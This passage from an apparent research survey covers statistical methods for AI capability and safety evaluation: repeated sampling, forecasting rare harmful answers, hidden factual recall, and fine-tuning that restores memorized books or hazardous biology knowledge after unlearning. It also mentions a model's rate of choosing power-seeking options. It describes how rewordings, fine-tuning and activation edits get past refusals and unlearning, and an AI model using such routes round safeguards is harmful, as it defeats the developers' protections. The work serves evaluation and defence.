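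Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a smoothed version of the method to knowledge. They asked chat models for 20 mathematical theorems at a time, 30,000 times, then confirmed the names in reference works and merged duplicates. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702. But a larger share of GPT-4o's theorems appeared rarely, and the method estimated a higher total for GPT-4o (1,189) than for GPT-3.5 (1,064).

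The researchers validated the method by hiding part of their data and predicting how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were accurate, but they extrapolated to at most three times the data used, while the published totals extrapolate to a hundred times. The totals also depend on the prompt. By this method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would know about 201 theorems, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters would know 1,331. Claude probably kept returning to the same famous theorems, so its total reflects how it answers this prompt more than how many theorems it knows.

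### Counting software flaws

Testers could also use Good-Turing estimation for other findings they can count, such as distinct flaws in a program. Suppose an AI agent examines the program in 200 independent runs, each run ends with one confirmed flaw, and 30 flaws come up in only one run each. The chance that another run will end with a new flaw is then about 30/200, or 15 percent. A developer could use this figure to decide whether to do more runs.

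However, the count must exclude duplicates and false alarms. If 10 of those 30 flaws are actually common flaws described differently, the figure drops to 10 percent. False alarms raise the figure because a spurious finding seldom recurs. With only 200 findings, the general error bound is about 36 percentage points, so the developer shouldn't read much into the difference between 10 and 15 percent.

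The estimate covers only what this agent would find with these tools and instructions. A better technique could expose a class of flaws that none of the 200 runs found, as a change in prompting did with ChatGPT. The method is therefore more useful for deciding when to stop a particular search than for showing that a model can't find anything else.

### Measuring success over many attempts

Most dangerous-capability evaluations set fixed tasks, and the relevant measure is then pass@k. A tester could make exactly k attempts per task and count the tasks solved at least once, but the result would vary a lot from one round to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead made n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and counted the c that succeeded. If someone picks k of the n attempts at random, the chance that at least one is a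 success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaged over all tasks, this gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k. With one success in ten attempts, for example, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50 percent.

Estimating p, the chance of success, as c/n (successes divided by attempts) and putting it into the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives a result that is too low on average. For example, a model that solves a task 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If many testers each made 100 attempts and used this method, their estimates would average only 47 percent.

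Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short problems. It solved 28.8 percent with one attempt per problem and 70.2 percent with 100. The best temperature also depended on the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied. Testing with the settings that work best for one attempt can therefore underestimate what a user would get from many attempts.

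A made-up benchmark shows how much a single attempt can conceal. Suppose that a model has a 50 percent chance of success on 20 of 100 tasks, a 1 percent chance on another 30 and no chance on the remaining 50:

| Attempts per task | Expected share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% |
| 10 | 22.8% |
| 100 | 39.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% |

One attempt per task mostly measures the 20 easier tasks. A hundred attempts find about 19 of the 30 hard ones, and the other 11 still look the same as the 50 impossible ones. The average success rate doesn't help either. If every task had a 10.3 percent chance of success, a hundred attempts would solve practically all of them. What matters is how the chances are spread across tasks, and especially how many are small without being zero. (Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, adds abilities or mainly makes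 such rare successes common.)

### From one attempt to ten thousand

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times. The models are old now, but few later studies have sampled so heavily. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 percent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, compared with 43 percent for the best single-attempt system at the time.

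Repeated attempts could also be cheap. With the same software tools, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of issues and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24 percent and cost $39. An evaluator who gives every model one attempt may therefore underestimate what someone with a fixed budget could do with a cheap model.

More attempts did not always help. None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. For any one problem, this rules out a success rate above about 0.03 percent with 95 percent confidence, but only for that prompt and those sampling settings.

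Llama 3 70B solved every grade-school math problem in the sample except one, which was marked wrong all 10,000 times because the answer key was incorrect. The smaller Llama 3 8B sometimes gave the incorrect answer and received credit for it. Of the 122 programming problems that the researchers could check, 35 had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. On SWE-bench Lite, the tests for 11.3 percent of the issues could give different results for the same solution. More attempts give a model more chances to pass an unreliable test by luck, and a test that rejects correct work can hide a skill no matter how often the model shows it.

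### Predicting the results of more attempts

The share of problems solved tends to rise smoothly with the number of attempts, which suggests that testers could forecast it. In many cases, the unsolved share falls roughly as a power law, by the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. This is much slower than the decline for a single problem, where the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ if each attempt succeeds with probability p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slow decline to a small number of very hard problems, which make up most of the unsolved share once the model has solved the others. If the share of problems with a success rate below p is proportional to pᵇ for small p, the unsolved share falls in proportion to 1/kᵇ. When b is 0.5, it takes 100 times as many attempts to cut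 the unsolved share to a tenth.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) used this idea for forecasting in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The unbiased formula for pass@k works only if testers have made at least k attempts per task, so they have to extrapolate when k is larger than the number of attempts. Researchers usually do this by drawing a straight line through the results on a logarithmic scale. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues instead estimated how success rates are distributed across tasks, making most of their attempts on the hardest ones. Their forecasts matched the results of 10,000 attempts per task more closely than those of the older methods did.

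Their method assumes that every task has some chance of success, however small, so it always predicts that the model will solve every task given enough attempts. On the made-up benchmark above, the model would never solve more than 50 percent of the tasks. The method can predict how quickly rare successes will accumulate, but an evaluator can't use it to determine whether the model could ever solve a task it has never solved.

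### Forecasting the most dangerous question

Jones and colleagues asked many different questions instead of repeating one. They used extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast the highest chance of a harmful answer to any single question in a much larger set.

The researchers converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). In many kinds of data, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in their test and extended it. For example, if the most dangerous of 100 questions typically has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of a harmful answer and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance, the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the trend continues, it shrinks by another third each time the number of questions grows tenfold, which gives a chance of about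 1 in 460 for the most dangerous of 10,000 questions and 1 in 60 for the most dangerous of 100,000. A test of 1,000 questions with one answer each would probably have produced no harmful answers.

The forecasts of the probability of one specific harmful sentence were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to the scores for all the questions instead of only the highest scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method.

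In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per question from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful instructions in any wording. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking and similar options on multiple-choice questions under different instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points.

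All of this assumes that the questions asked after release resemble those in the test, and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. The largest question sets were at most a thousand times the size of the tests, while a popular chatbot answers billions of questions.

Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate, with fewer samples, how likely a model is to give a harmful answer in any wording. They altered a copy of the model so that it complied more often, sampled answers from the copy, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the copy. This method, called importance sampling, requires access to the model's weights. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, which takes ten to twenty times as many samples from the original model. The same weighting could in principle be used to estimate how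 often a model would solve a task that a specially trained copy solves easily. For long solutions, though, the two probabilities can differ so much that a few samples determine the estimate.

Any such figure also depends on which prompts the tester considers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. They kept the prompts that led to the longest answers, generated variations on them and repeated the process. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach behavior that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. They needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate. However, the estimates changed substantially when the researchers generated the prompts differently, and they warn against treating the results as rates in actual use.

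OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of a model's misbehavior with the rates in actual use. To make the forecasts, the researchers took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply and counted the cases of misbehavior. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, for a behavior that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, particularly in the tools available to the model. Changes in what users asked mattered less. An unrealistic test environment may similarly distort an evaluator's results more than an imperfect choice of questions.

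### What independent attempts leave out

Repeated sampling carries over best from extraction to tasks where the user can easily check success, as an attacker often can with software exploits. A novice with 10,000 laboratory protocols, only one of them correct, may be no better off than with none. On a set of math problems, Brown and colleagues measured both how often a model produced a correct answer and how often that answer could be picked out. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly at least once rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. But when the researchers had to choose one answer without the key, by majority vote or with another model's ratings, the largest improvement in the share they got right was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. Users often lack the answer key that evaluators have, so on tasks like these evaluators should also report how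 often a user could pick out the correct answer.

The formulas for many attempts assume that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. This is nearly true in extraction, but in hacking a failed attempt often produces an error message that helps with the next. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that learn from such feedback. A pass@k score from separate attempts can therefore understate what a persistent attacker would achieve, especially if the evaluator also limits the number of tokens per attempt.

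Many attempts with one prompt can still miss an answer that a different wording would often produce. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28 percent with the most effective rewording. At those rates, ten thousand attempts with the original would have about a 0.1 percent chance of producing at least one harmful answer, while ten attempts with the rewording would have about a 96 percent chance.

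## Facts that models store but fail to recall

A model may get a factual question wrong because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but can't recall it. Facts are a useful case between memorized text and skills. The tester can compare the output with a right answer, as with text, but the model can word that answer in many ways and give it in reply to new questions, as with a skill. To look for stored facts, some researchers train a classifier to read the model's internal state, while others give the model the text from which it probably learned the fact.

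### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) measures a model's knowledge of a fact by how well the model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. For each question, the score K is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer ranks higher.

The ranking depends on how the researchers rate the answers. They can use the probability that the model generates an answer, or they can show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct and use the probability that it replies "yes". They call these ratings *external* because they use only the model's output probabilities. An *internal* rating can also use hidden states, the numbers that a model computes between reading its input and producing its output. If an internal rating gives a higher K than every external one, the researchers conclude that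 the model has hidden knowledge.

Their internal rating came from a linear classifier, which converts a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state into a probability that the answer is correct. They trained it on 2,000 questions the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, and paired each right answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature. If they had included questions the model couldn't answer, the classifier might have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer instead of which answer was right.

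The test had roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, which are hard to guess. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and used another model to grade the answers. If the reference answer was missing from the sample, they added it.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent and "Volvo" about 1 percent. It never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gave eight pairs to rank. Generation probability ranked three correctly, for a K of 0.375, while the classifier ranked all eight correctly.

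On average, K was 40 percent higher with the classifier than with the best external rating. The difference was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama 3 8B, which was fairly good at checking proposed answers when asked.

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Repeated sampling is of little use when the right answer is this improbable. Teacher forcing wouldn't reveal the fact either, because it would only confirm the low probability. Memorized text is different because, by definition, it has an unusually high probability.

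The missing answers also limit how much it helps to sample many answers and choose the best. Greedy decoding answered 21.2 percent of the questions correctly, and using the classifier to choose among 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 percent. When the researchers added the reference answer to the candidates, accuracy rose to 32 percent.

Most recall failures may be less extreme. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve factual recall and found that, before this training, the models could usually produce the newly recalled facts within 256 attempts.

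### What the classifier may have learned

A classifier can recognize right answers without reading a fact stored in the language model, for example by learning the answers from its own training data. To reduce this risk, Gekhman, Ben David and their co-authors removed training questions that overlapped with the test. Training on half as many questions worked nearly as well, which suggests that the classifier wasn't accumulating facts.

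Clues in the wording are a more serious problem. For example, a book's title may reveal its language, which makes some authors more plausible than others. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models generate their own answers, ten simple features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as classifiers that read hidden states.

The design of *Inside-Out* may have given the classifier another clue about which answers were right. The right answers in the training data all matched the wording of the reference database exactly, so the classifier could have learned to favor that style. The reference answers that the researchers added to the test had the same style. However, the model also readily produced the right answers used in training. If the classifier had simply learned to favor likely answers, it would have ranked the ones the model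 never sampled low.

Researchers have proposed controls for such problems. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, suggested comparing a classifier's accuracy with its accuracy on an artificial task. This task uses random labels, so a classifier that does almost as well on it may owe its success to its own capacity to learn, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a test that uses a second model's hidden states. If these predict the first model's errors as well as its own do, the classifier is probably relying on features of the question that any model could detect. Without such controls, the 9 percent figure suggests but doesn't establish that the models had stored those facts.

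The evidence is stronger when the model has to produce the answer itself. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first token of the right answer and let the model continue with greedy decoding. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers were at least two tokens long. Supplying a random first token lowered accuracy. Similarly, greedy decoding missed the Pythia passage because a single token was the model's second choice.

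A first token is also a hint, since someone told that an Olympic host city starts with "P" may guess Paris. To control for this, Sok and colleagues tested four models with both the correct first token and an incorrect one. The incorrect token began an answer of the same type, and the model had considered it about equally likely. If the token were only a hint, the models should have been equally sure how to continue from either. They were more certain after the correct token in 60 to 67 percent of cases, where chance would give 50 percent. This suggests that the models had some relevant knowledge, but the difference is modest, and some correct answers may still have been guesses.

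### Restoring the original context

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested for stored facts using only the models' outputs. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and, for each fact, gave the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. One prompt had the model continue the text, and the other had it answer a question about the missing fact. They sampled eight answers to each prompt and counted a fact as stored, or "encoded", if more than half of the gradable answers to either prompt were correct.

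This test closely resembles the one for discoverable memorization, which also prompts a model with the true preceding text. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge the connection and say their criterion agrees with the probabilistic framework of Hayes and colleagues. The main difference is the scoring. Extraction researchers usually look for 50 exact tokens, while this test accepts the right fact in any wording, as judged by an AI grader.

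To test recall, the researchers removed the article and asked four short questions. Two asked for the fact in the direction in which the article states it, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig. The other two reversed it, by asking which band played its first gig at that club. A model had to answer all four correctly more than half the time, either directly or after thinking, which here means generating reasoning before the answer. The results placed each fact in one of five profiles:

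| Profile | Stored? | Recalled? | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 36.2% | 61.6% | 72.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 8.6% | 21.5% | 14.9% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 31.6% | 12.2% | 10.9% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 23.1% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

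The strongest of the 13 models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third when they answered without thinking. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. Over the same range, facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall became more common.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two prompts, but as recalled only if it passes all four questions. A model with an independent 93 percent chance of passing each question would pass all four only about 75 percent of the time. Even under a milder standard that counts only the two forward questions, GPT-5 failed to recall about 17 percent of the facts it had stored.

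Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 percent from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6 percent of the stored facts in the first group and 63.3 percent in the second. Reversed questions were also harder for nearly all models, but not in multiple choice, where the models could often recognize an answer they couldn't produce.

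### Whether the context gives the answer away

With a hundred words of context, a model may be able to make a good guess at a fact it never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose answers that couldn't be guessed from the text, and they didn't let the model think during the storage test, so that it couldn't work the answer out. Gemma 3 1B passed the test for only 14 percent of facts, so a weak model usually can't guess the answer from the context. A stronger model may be better at guessing.

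A better control, borrowed from extraction research, is to test the model on facts from articles about events after its training ended. The share it gets right would show how often guessing succeeds.

A second control should measure the effect of adding any text at all, by testing the model with an unrelated passage of the same length as the original article. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) studied how models resolve conflicts between a memorized fact and a statement in the prompt, and found that unrelated prose could have the same effect as coherent supporting context. If the unrelated passage improves recall as much as the original article does, the improvement doesn't depend on restoring the right context.

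### What thinking adds

Models trained to think before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly, but below 20 percent of the facts that hadn't passed the storage test. Their answers also became more consistent across attempts, so the gain didn't come only from varied guesses that were sometimes right. The Gemma models, which the researchers prompted to reason step by step, more often gave at least one right answer but were less consistent.

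Reasoning can help a model answer a question that needs only one fact, though it isn't obvious why. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Reasoning raised the share of questions the models answered correctly at least once in 100 attempts, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The models therefore reached answers with reasoning that they did not reach by repeated sampling without it.

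To test whether extra computation was enough to improve Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall, the researchers replaced its reasoning with the sentence "Let me think," repeated until the text was as long as the original. Accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent, and on another from 45.7 to 55.4 percent. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so part of the gain came from the extra computation. But adding more filler eventually stopped helping, and no amount of it matched real reasoning over many attempts.

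To test whether recalling related facts helps, the researchers collected the facts that the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. These facts helped considerably more than filler of similar length. In one example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal until it received a list of the first nine, which it had produced while reasoning. Evaluators who ask for only a short answer may therefore prevent a model from generating the context it needs.

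Models invent some of the facts they generate in this way. On the harder set of questions, 41.4 percent of answers were correct when every fact the model recalled was true, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Difficult questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. This still doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers, since one failure of recall could lead to both. Thinking doesn't make a model's answers reliable, and a novice may not notice an invented step.

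### Low scores on biology and chemistry tests

None of these experiments measured how much hazardous specialist knowledge models store. The figure of 95 to 98 percent comes from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to prioritize in training. A result from an obscure paper may have appeared in the training data only once, and a developer may have deliberately removed dangerous documents. Many low scores will be recall failures if specialist facts behave like the rarer facts on Wikipedia, but thinking and better prompts will seldom help if the model never saw those facts. Evaluators could test which is true by applying the method of Calderon and colleagues to harmless specialist papers. Testing a frontier model on the Wikipedia facts cost about $500.

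A low score on a biology or chemistry test is most likely to reflect recall failures if the model had to answer open questions about rare facts without thinking first. Asking the same questions as multiple choice can help check for this. If the model picks the right option much more often than chance but can't produce the answer without the options, it may have stored the fact, although the options can also allow an informed guess. A score near chance on multiple choice, even with thinking, is better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, provided that it is trying.

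A test's instructions and grading can also hide what a model knows. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines tests that let a model reply "unsure". When the researchers blocked that reply, Llama 3 70B's accuracy on questions about well-known subjects rose from 11.2 to 23 percent. They also report that the right answer was often among the model's most probable first tokens, but they counted any token that shared three consecutive characters with the answer, so some matches were probably accidental. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that most of the apparent recall failures it examined after fine-tuning came from answers in the wrong format or of the wrong length. Evaluators should read a sample of wrong answers before they conclude that a model lacks the facts.

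A risk assessment also depends on who could recover the fact. Any user can ask a model to think for longer, so an evaluation without thinking may understate what an ordinary user could obtain. Restoring the original context requires the source document, and someone who has that document may not need the model to recall its contents. A fact recovered this way is therefore less worrying, unless other prompts would also recover it.

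Even perfect recall wouldn't show that a model can carry out a procedure or guide someone through it. A model may recall the temperatures for PCR, a standard reaction that copies DNA, yet be unable to work out why an attempt produced no copies. Also, if a procedure depends on ten facts and the model has an independent 90 percent chance of recalling each, it will recall all ten only about 35 percent of the time.

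A model with poor recall may still give practical help, since a user or a search tool can supply the missing facts. To test this, evaluators can put the necessary facts in the prompt and see whether the model can plan the work, adapt it to the available equipment and diagnose mistakes. If it fails, poor recall is unlikely to be the reason.

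## What further training brings back

Prompting and repeated sampling leave a model's weights unchanged, but a tester can also change the weights by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a relatively small set of examples. If fine-tuning on some texts makes a model recite long passages from others, the model must have stored those passages earlier. Post-training would then have suppressed them without removing them, as it apparently had in the ChatGPT model that recited far more text once it left its conversational style. Researchers have tried this with copyrighted books and with hazardous knowledge they had tried to delete.

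### Training on one author, reciting another

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 other books by 47 authors and generated 100 continuations for each summary. For 30 of these books, the training examples came from the same author's other work. For the other 51, all the examples came from Haruki Murakami's novels, and he wrote none of the 51.

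The researchers measured coverage, the share of a book's words that fall in runs of at least five words that the model also produced. They combined matches from all the continuations and excluded phrases already in the summary. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4 percent, and its longest exact run was 26 words. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35 percent on the same-author books and 49 percent on books by authors other than Murakami.

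How much a model recited depended mostly on the book, so the higher second figure doesn't mean that training on Murakami's novels works better than training on an author's own. The two groups contain different books, and the second includes bestsellers such as *Twilight*. Coverage was generally higher for popular books. When the researchers tried five other pairings of a training author with an unrelated test author, coverage was almost the same as after training on Murakami.

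Outsiders can't test GPT-4o or Gemini as they were before post-training, so these results don't show how much text post-training had suppressed. Llama 3.1 405B allows that comparison because Meta released both the base model and an instruction-tuned version. The base model's coverage reached 92.0 percent, with covered stretches of up to 2,680 words. Instruction tuning lowered coverage to 10.5–24.5 percent, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami then raised it to 49.7–80.3 percent. Two French novels followed the same pattern, although all the training examples were in English.

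Books can sometimes be recovered from a commercial model without further training. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained nearly all of two copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and at least 70 percent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Most of their experiments, however, yielded 10 percent of a book or less.

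The fine-tuned models often recited a different part of the book from the one summarized. For GPT-4o, about 40 percent of the distinct recited runs longer than 20 words came from elsewhere in the book. These passages tended to resemble the summary in content, so the summary seems to have worked as a loose cue. Liu and colleagues found them by comparing each continuation with the whole book. An evaluator who checks only for the requested result may likewise miss other abilities that appear in the output.

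### What five-word matches can overstate

A coverage of 49 percent doesn't mean that a model can recite half the book. The results for GPT-4o after training on Murakami show how much the figure can conceal:

| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest exact run after, in words | Distinct runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 | 249 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 | 485 |
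| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 425 | 551 |
| *The Client* | 7.7% | 47.2% | 20 | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 17 | 0 |
| *Beach Read* | 7.2% | 38.0% | 17 | 0 |

GPT-4o had plainly memorized much of the first three books. For the last three, it covered between 38 and 47 percent of the words but never reproduced more than 20 in a row. With 100 continuations per passage, the model wrote about 100 times as many words as each book contains, so ordinary phrases had many chances to match.

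Short matches also account for most of the average coverage. Matches of only five to nine words made up about 77 percent of the covered words in the books by authors other than Murakami, and about 90 percent in the same-author books. In the first group, runs of at least 50 words made up 5.6 percent of the covered words, or less than 3 percent of the average book. Some books were far above that average, including *Coraline*, where such runs covered 69 percent of the text.

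Liu and colleagues estimated how much coverage arises by chance by comparing books with continuations that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books. The average coverage was 11 percent. The real chance level is probably higher, because a model prompted with a book's characters and events will use more of that book's phrases than a model writing about another story. A closer control would use a novel published after the model was trained and prompt the model with summaries of that novel's plot. The long runs are convincing without that control, because a 400-word match can't be a coincidence.

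### Why Woolf's novels worked and synthetic stories didn't

The researchers also replaced Murakami's novels with Virginia Woolf's, which are in the public domain, and tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. The models reproduced about as much of it as after training on Murakami. Training on 5,736 AI-written stories, the same number of examples as in the Murakami set, raised coverage only slightly and yielded almost no long runs. The models practiced expanding summaries in both cases, so that practice can't explain the difference.

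Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. The models had almost certainly been trained on Woolf's novels, while the synthetic stories were new to them. When a model has memorized the passage in a training example, it can do well on that example by recalling the text. Fine-tuning then strengthens recall, and the effect may spread to other memorized books. With an unfamiliar story, the model has nothing to recall and can only improve at composing.

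Unlike the novels, however, the synthetic stories were both new to the models and written by machines. Training on them may have taught the models a style different from Margaret Atwood's. Fine-tuning on human-written novels published after pretraining could separate the effect of novelty from the effect of style. If those novels also restored recall, prior exposure to the training examples would matter less than the researchers think.

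### Hazardous knowledge after unlearning

Developers can try to delete hazardous knowledge from a trained model instead of teaching the model to refuse questions about it. Researchers call this unlearning. By the end of 2024, several groups had found that the usual methods left much of the knowledge in place.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested Zephyr 7B, a small open model, on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They compared two unlearning methods with ordinary refusal training. One of them, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity when a hazardous topic comes up. The other, NPO, trains the model away from hazardous answers. The researchers always took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so that a refusal couldn't conceal what it knew. They then fine-tuned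 each version on ten examples of text that the unlearning was supposed to leave intact:

| Version of Zephyr 7B | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | not applicable |
| Unlearned with RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Trained to refuse | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Guessing would give 25 percent. After ten examples, the RMU version answered about 400 more questions correctly, far more than ten examples could have taught it. The researchers call the examples unrelated because they didn't overlap with the tested knowledge, but they could still come from neighboring fields such as general biology. With 1,000 such examples, all three versions recovered fully. The researchers also restored the RMU version to 64.7 percent without any training, by altering its internal activity as it ran, so the missing knowledge can't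 have come from fine-tuning.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), Hu, Fu and colleagues had earlier recovered both memorized text and hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning on related public information. To test this on text, they trained a small Llama model to memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, then to unlearn it. Fine-tuning the model on general facts about the characters, with none of the excerpt's wording, brought some of the text back verbatim.

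In the tests on hazardous knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned unlearned models on general information that didn't contain the answers. An AI judge scored the original Zephyr's answers 5.9 out of 10 on average. In one set of experiments, unlearning lowered the score to between 1 and 1.7, depending on the method, and fine-tuning raised it to about 5.1 or 5.2. Some of the gain may come from restored fluency, since in one example an unlearned model wrote barely readable text.

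Hu and colleagues also found limits to recovery. In a simplified experiment, they trained a model on lists of first names that included a particular pair, then made it unlearn the lists. Fine-tuning on text that ended with the first of the pair could bring back the second. This worked in every trial at the longest training setting when the pair had appeared seven times, in 23 percent of trials when it had appeared three times, and never when it had appeared once. Content that a model has learned only weakly may therefore be hard to recover by fine-tuning, which matters for specialist knowledge that appears in few documents.

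To explain why further training brings back unlearned facts, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the right answer. If unlearning erased a fact, the neurons that supported the answer should lose influence. With the common methods, they lost less influence than the influence against the answer gained. The models had largely kept the fact and learned to suppress it, and further training can disturb that suppression.

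The researchers then developed a method that limits this counteracting influence during unlearning. They tested it on facts about celebrities in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. After retraining on a tenth of the deleted facts, the model correctly answered 15 percent of questions about the rest. With six older methods, the figure ranged from 18 to 68 percent. Recovery was thus easy in the 2024 studies partly because of the unlearning methods they tested, and better methods may remove more.

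### Training on some facts and testing others

Fine-tuning can restore an old fact or teach it again. To distinguish the two, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, chose facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of major 20th-century events. They made the model unlearn all the facts, fine-tuned it on four fifths of them (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. Any improvement on the test questions should therefore come from knowledge still in the model.

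They measured success by the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

Both accuracies refer to the held-out facts. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate in Llama 3 8B was at least 88 percent with all three unlearning methods tested. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing contributes to both accuracies. If the original model scores 65 percent on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88 percent means the unlearned model gets back to about 57 percent. Guessing alone would give 25 percent, so the model has regained 32 of the 40 points above chance, or about four fifths.

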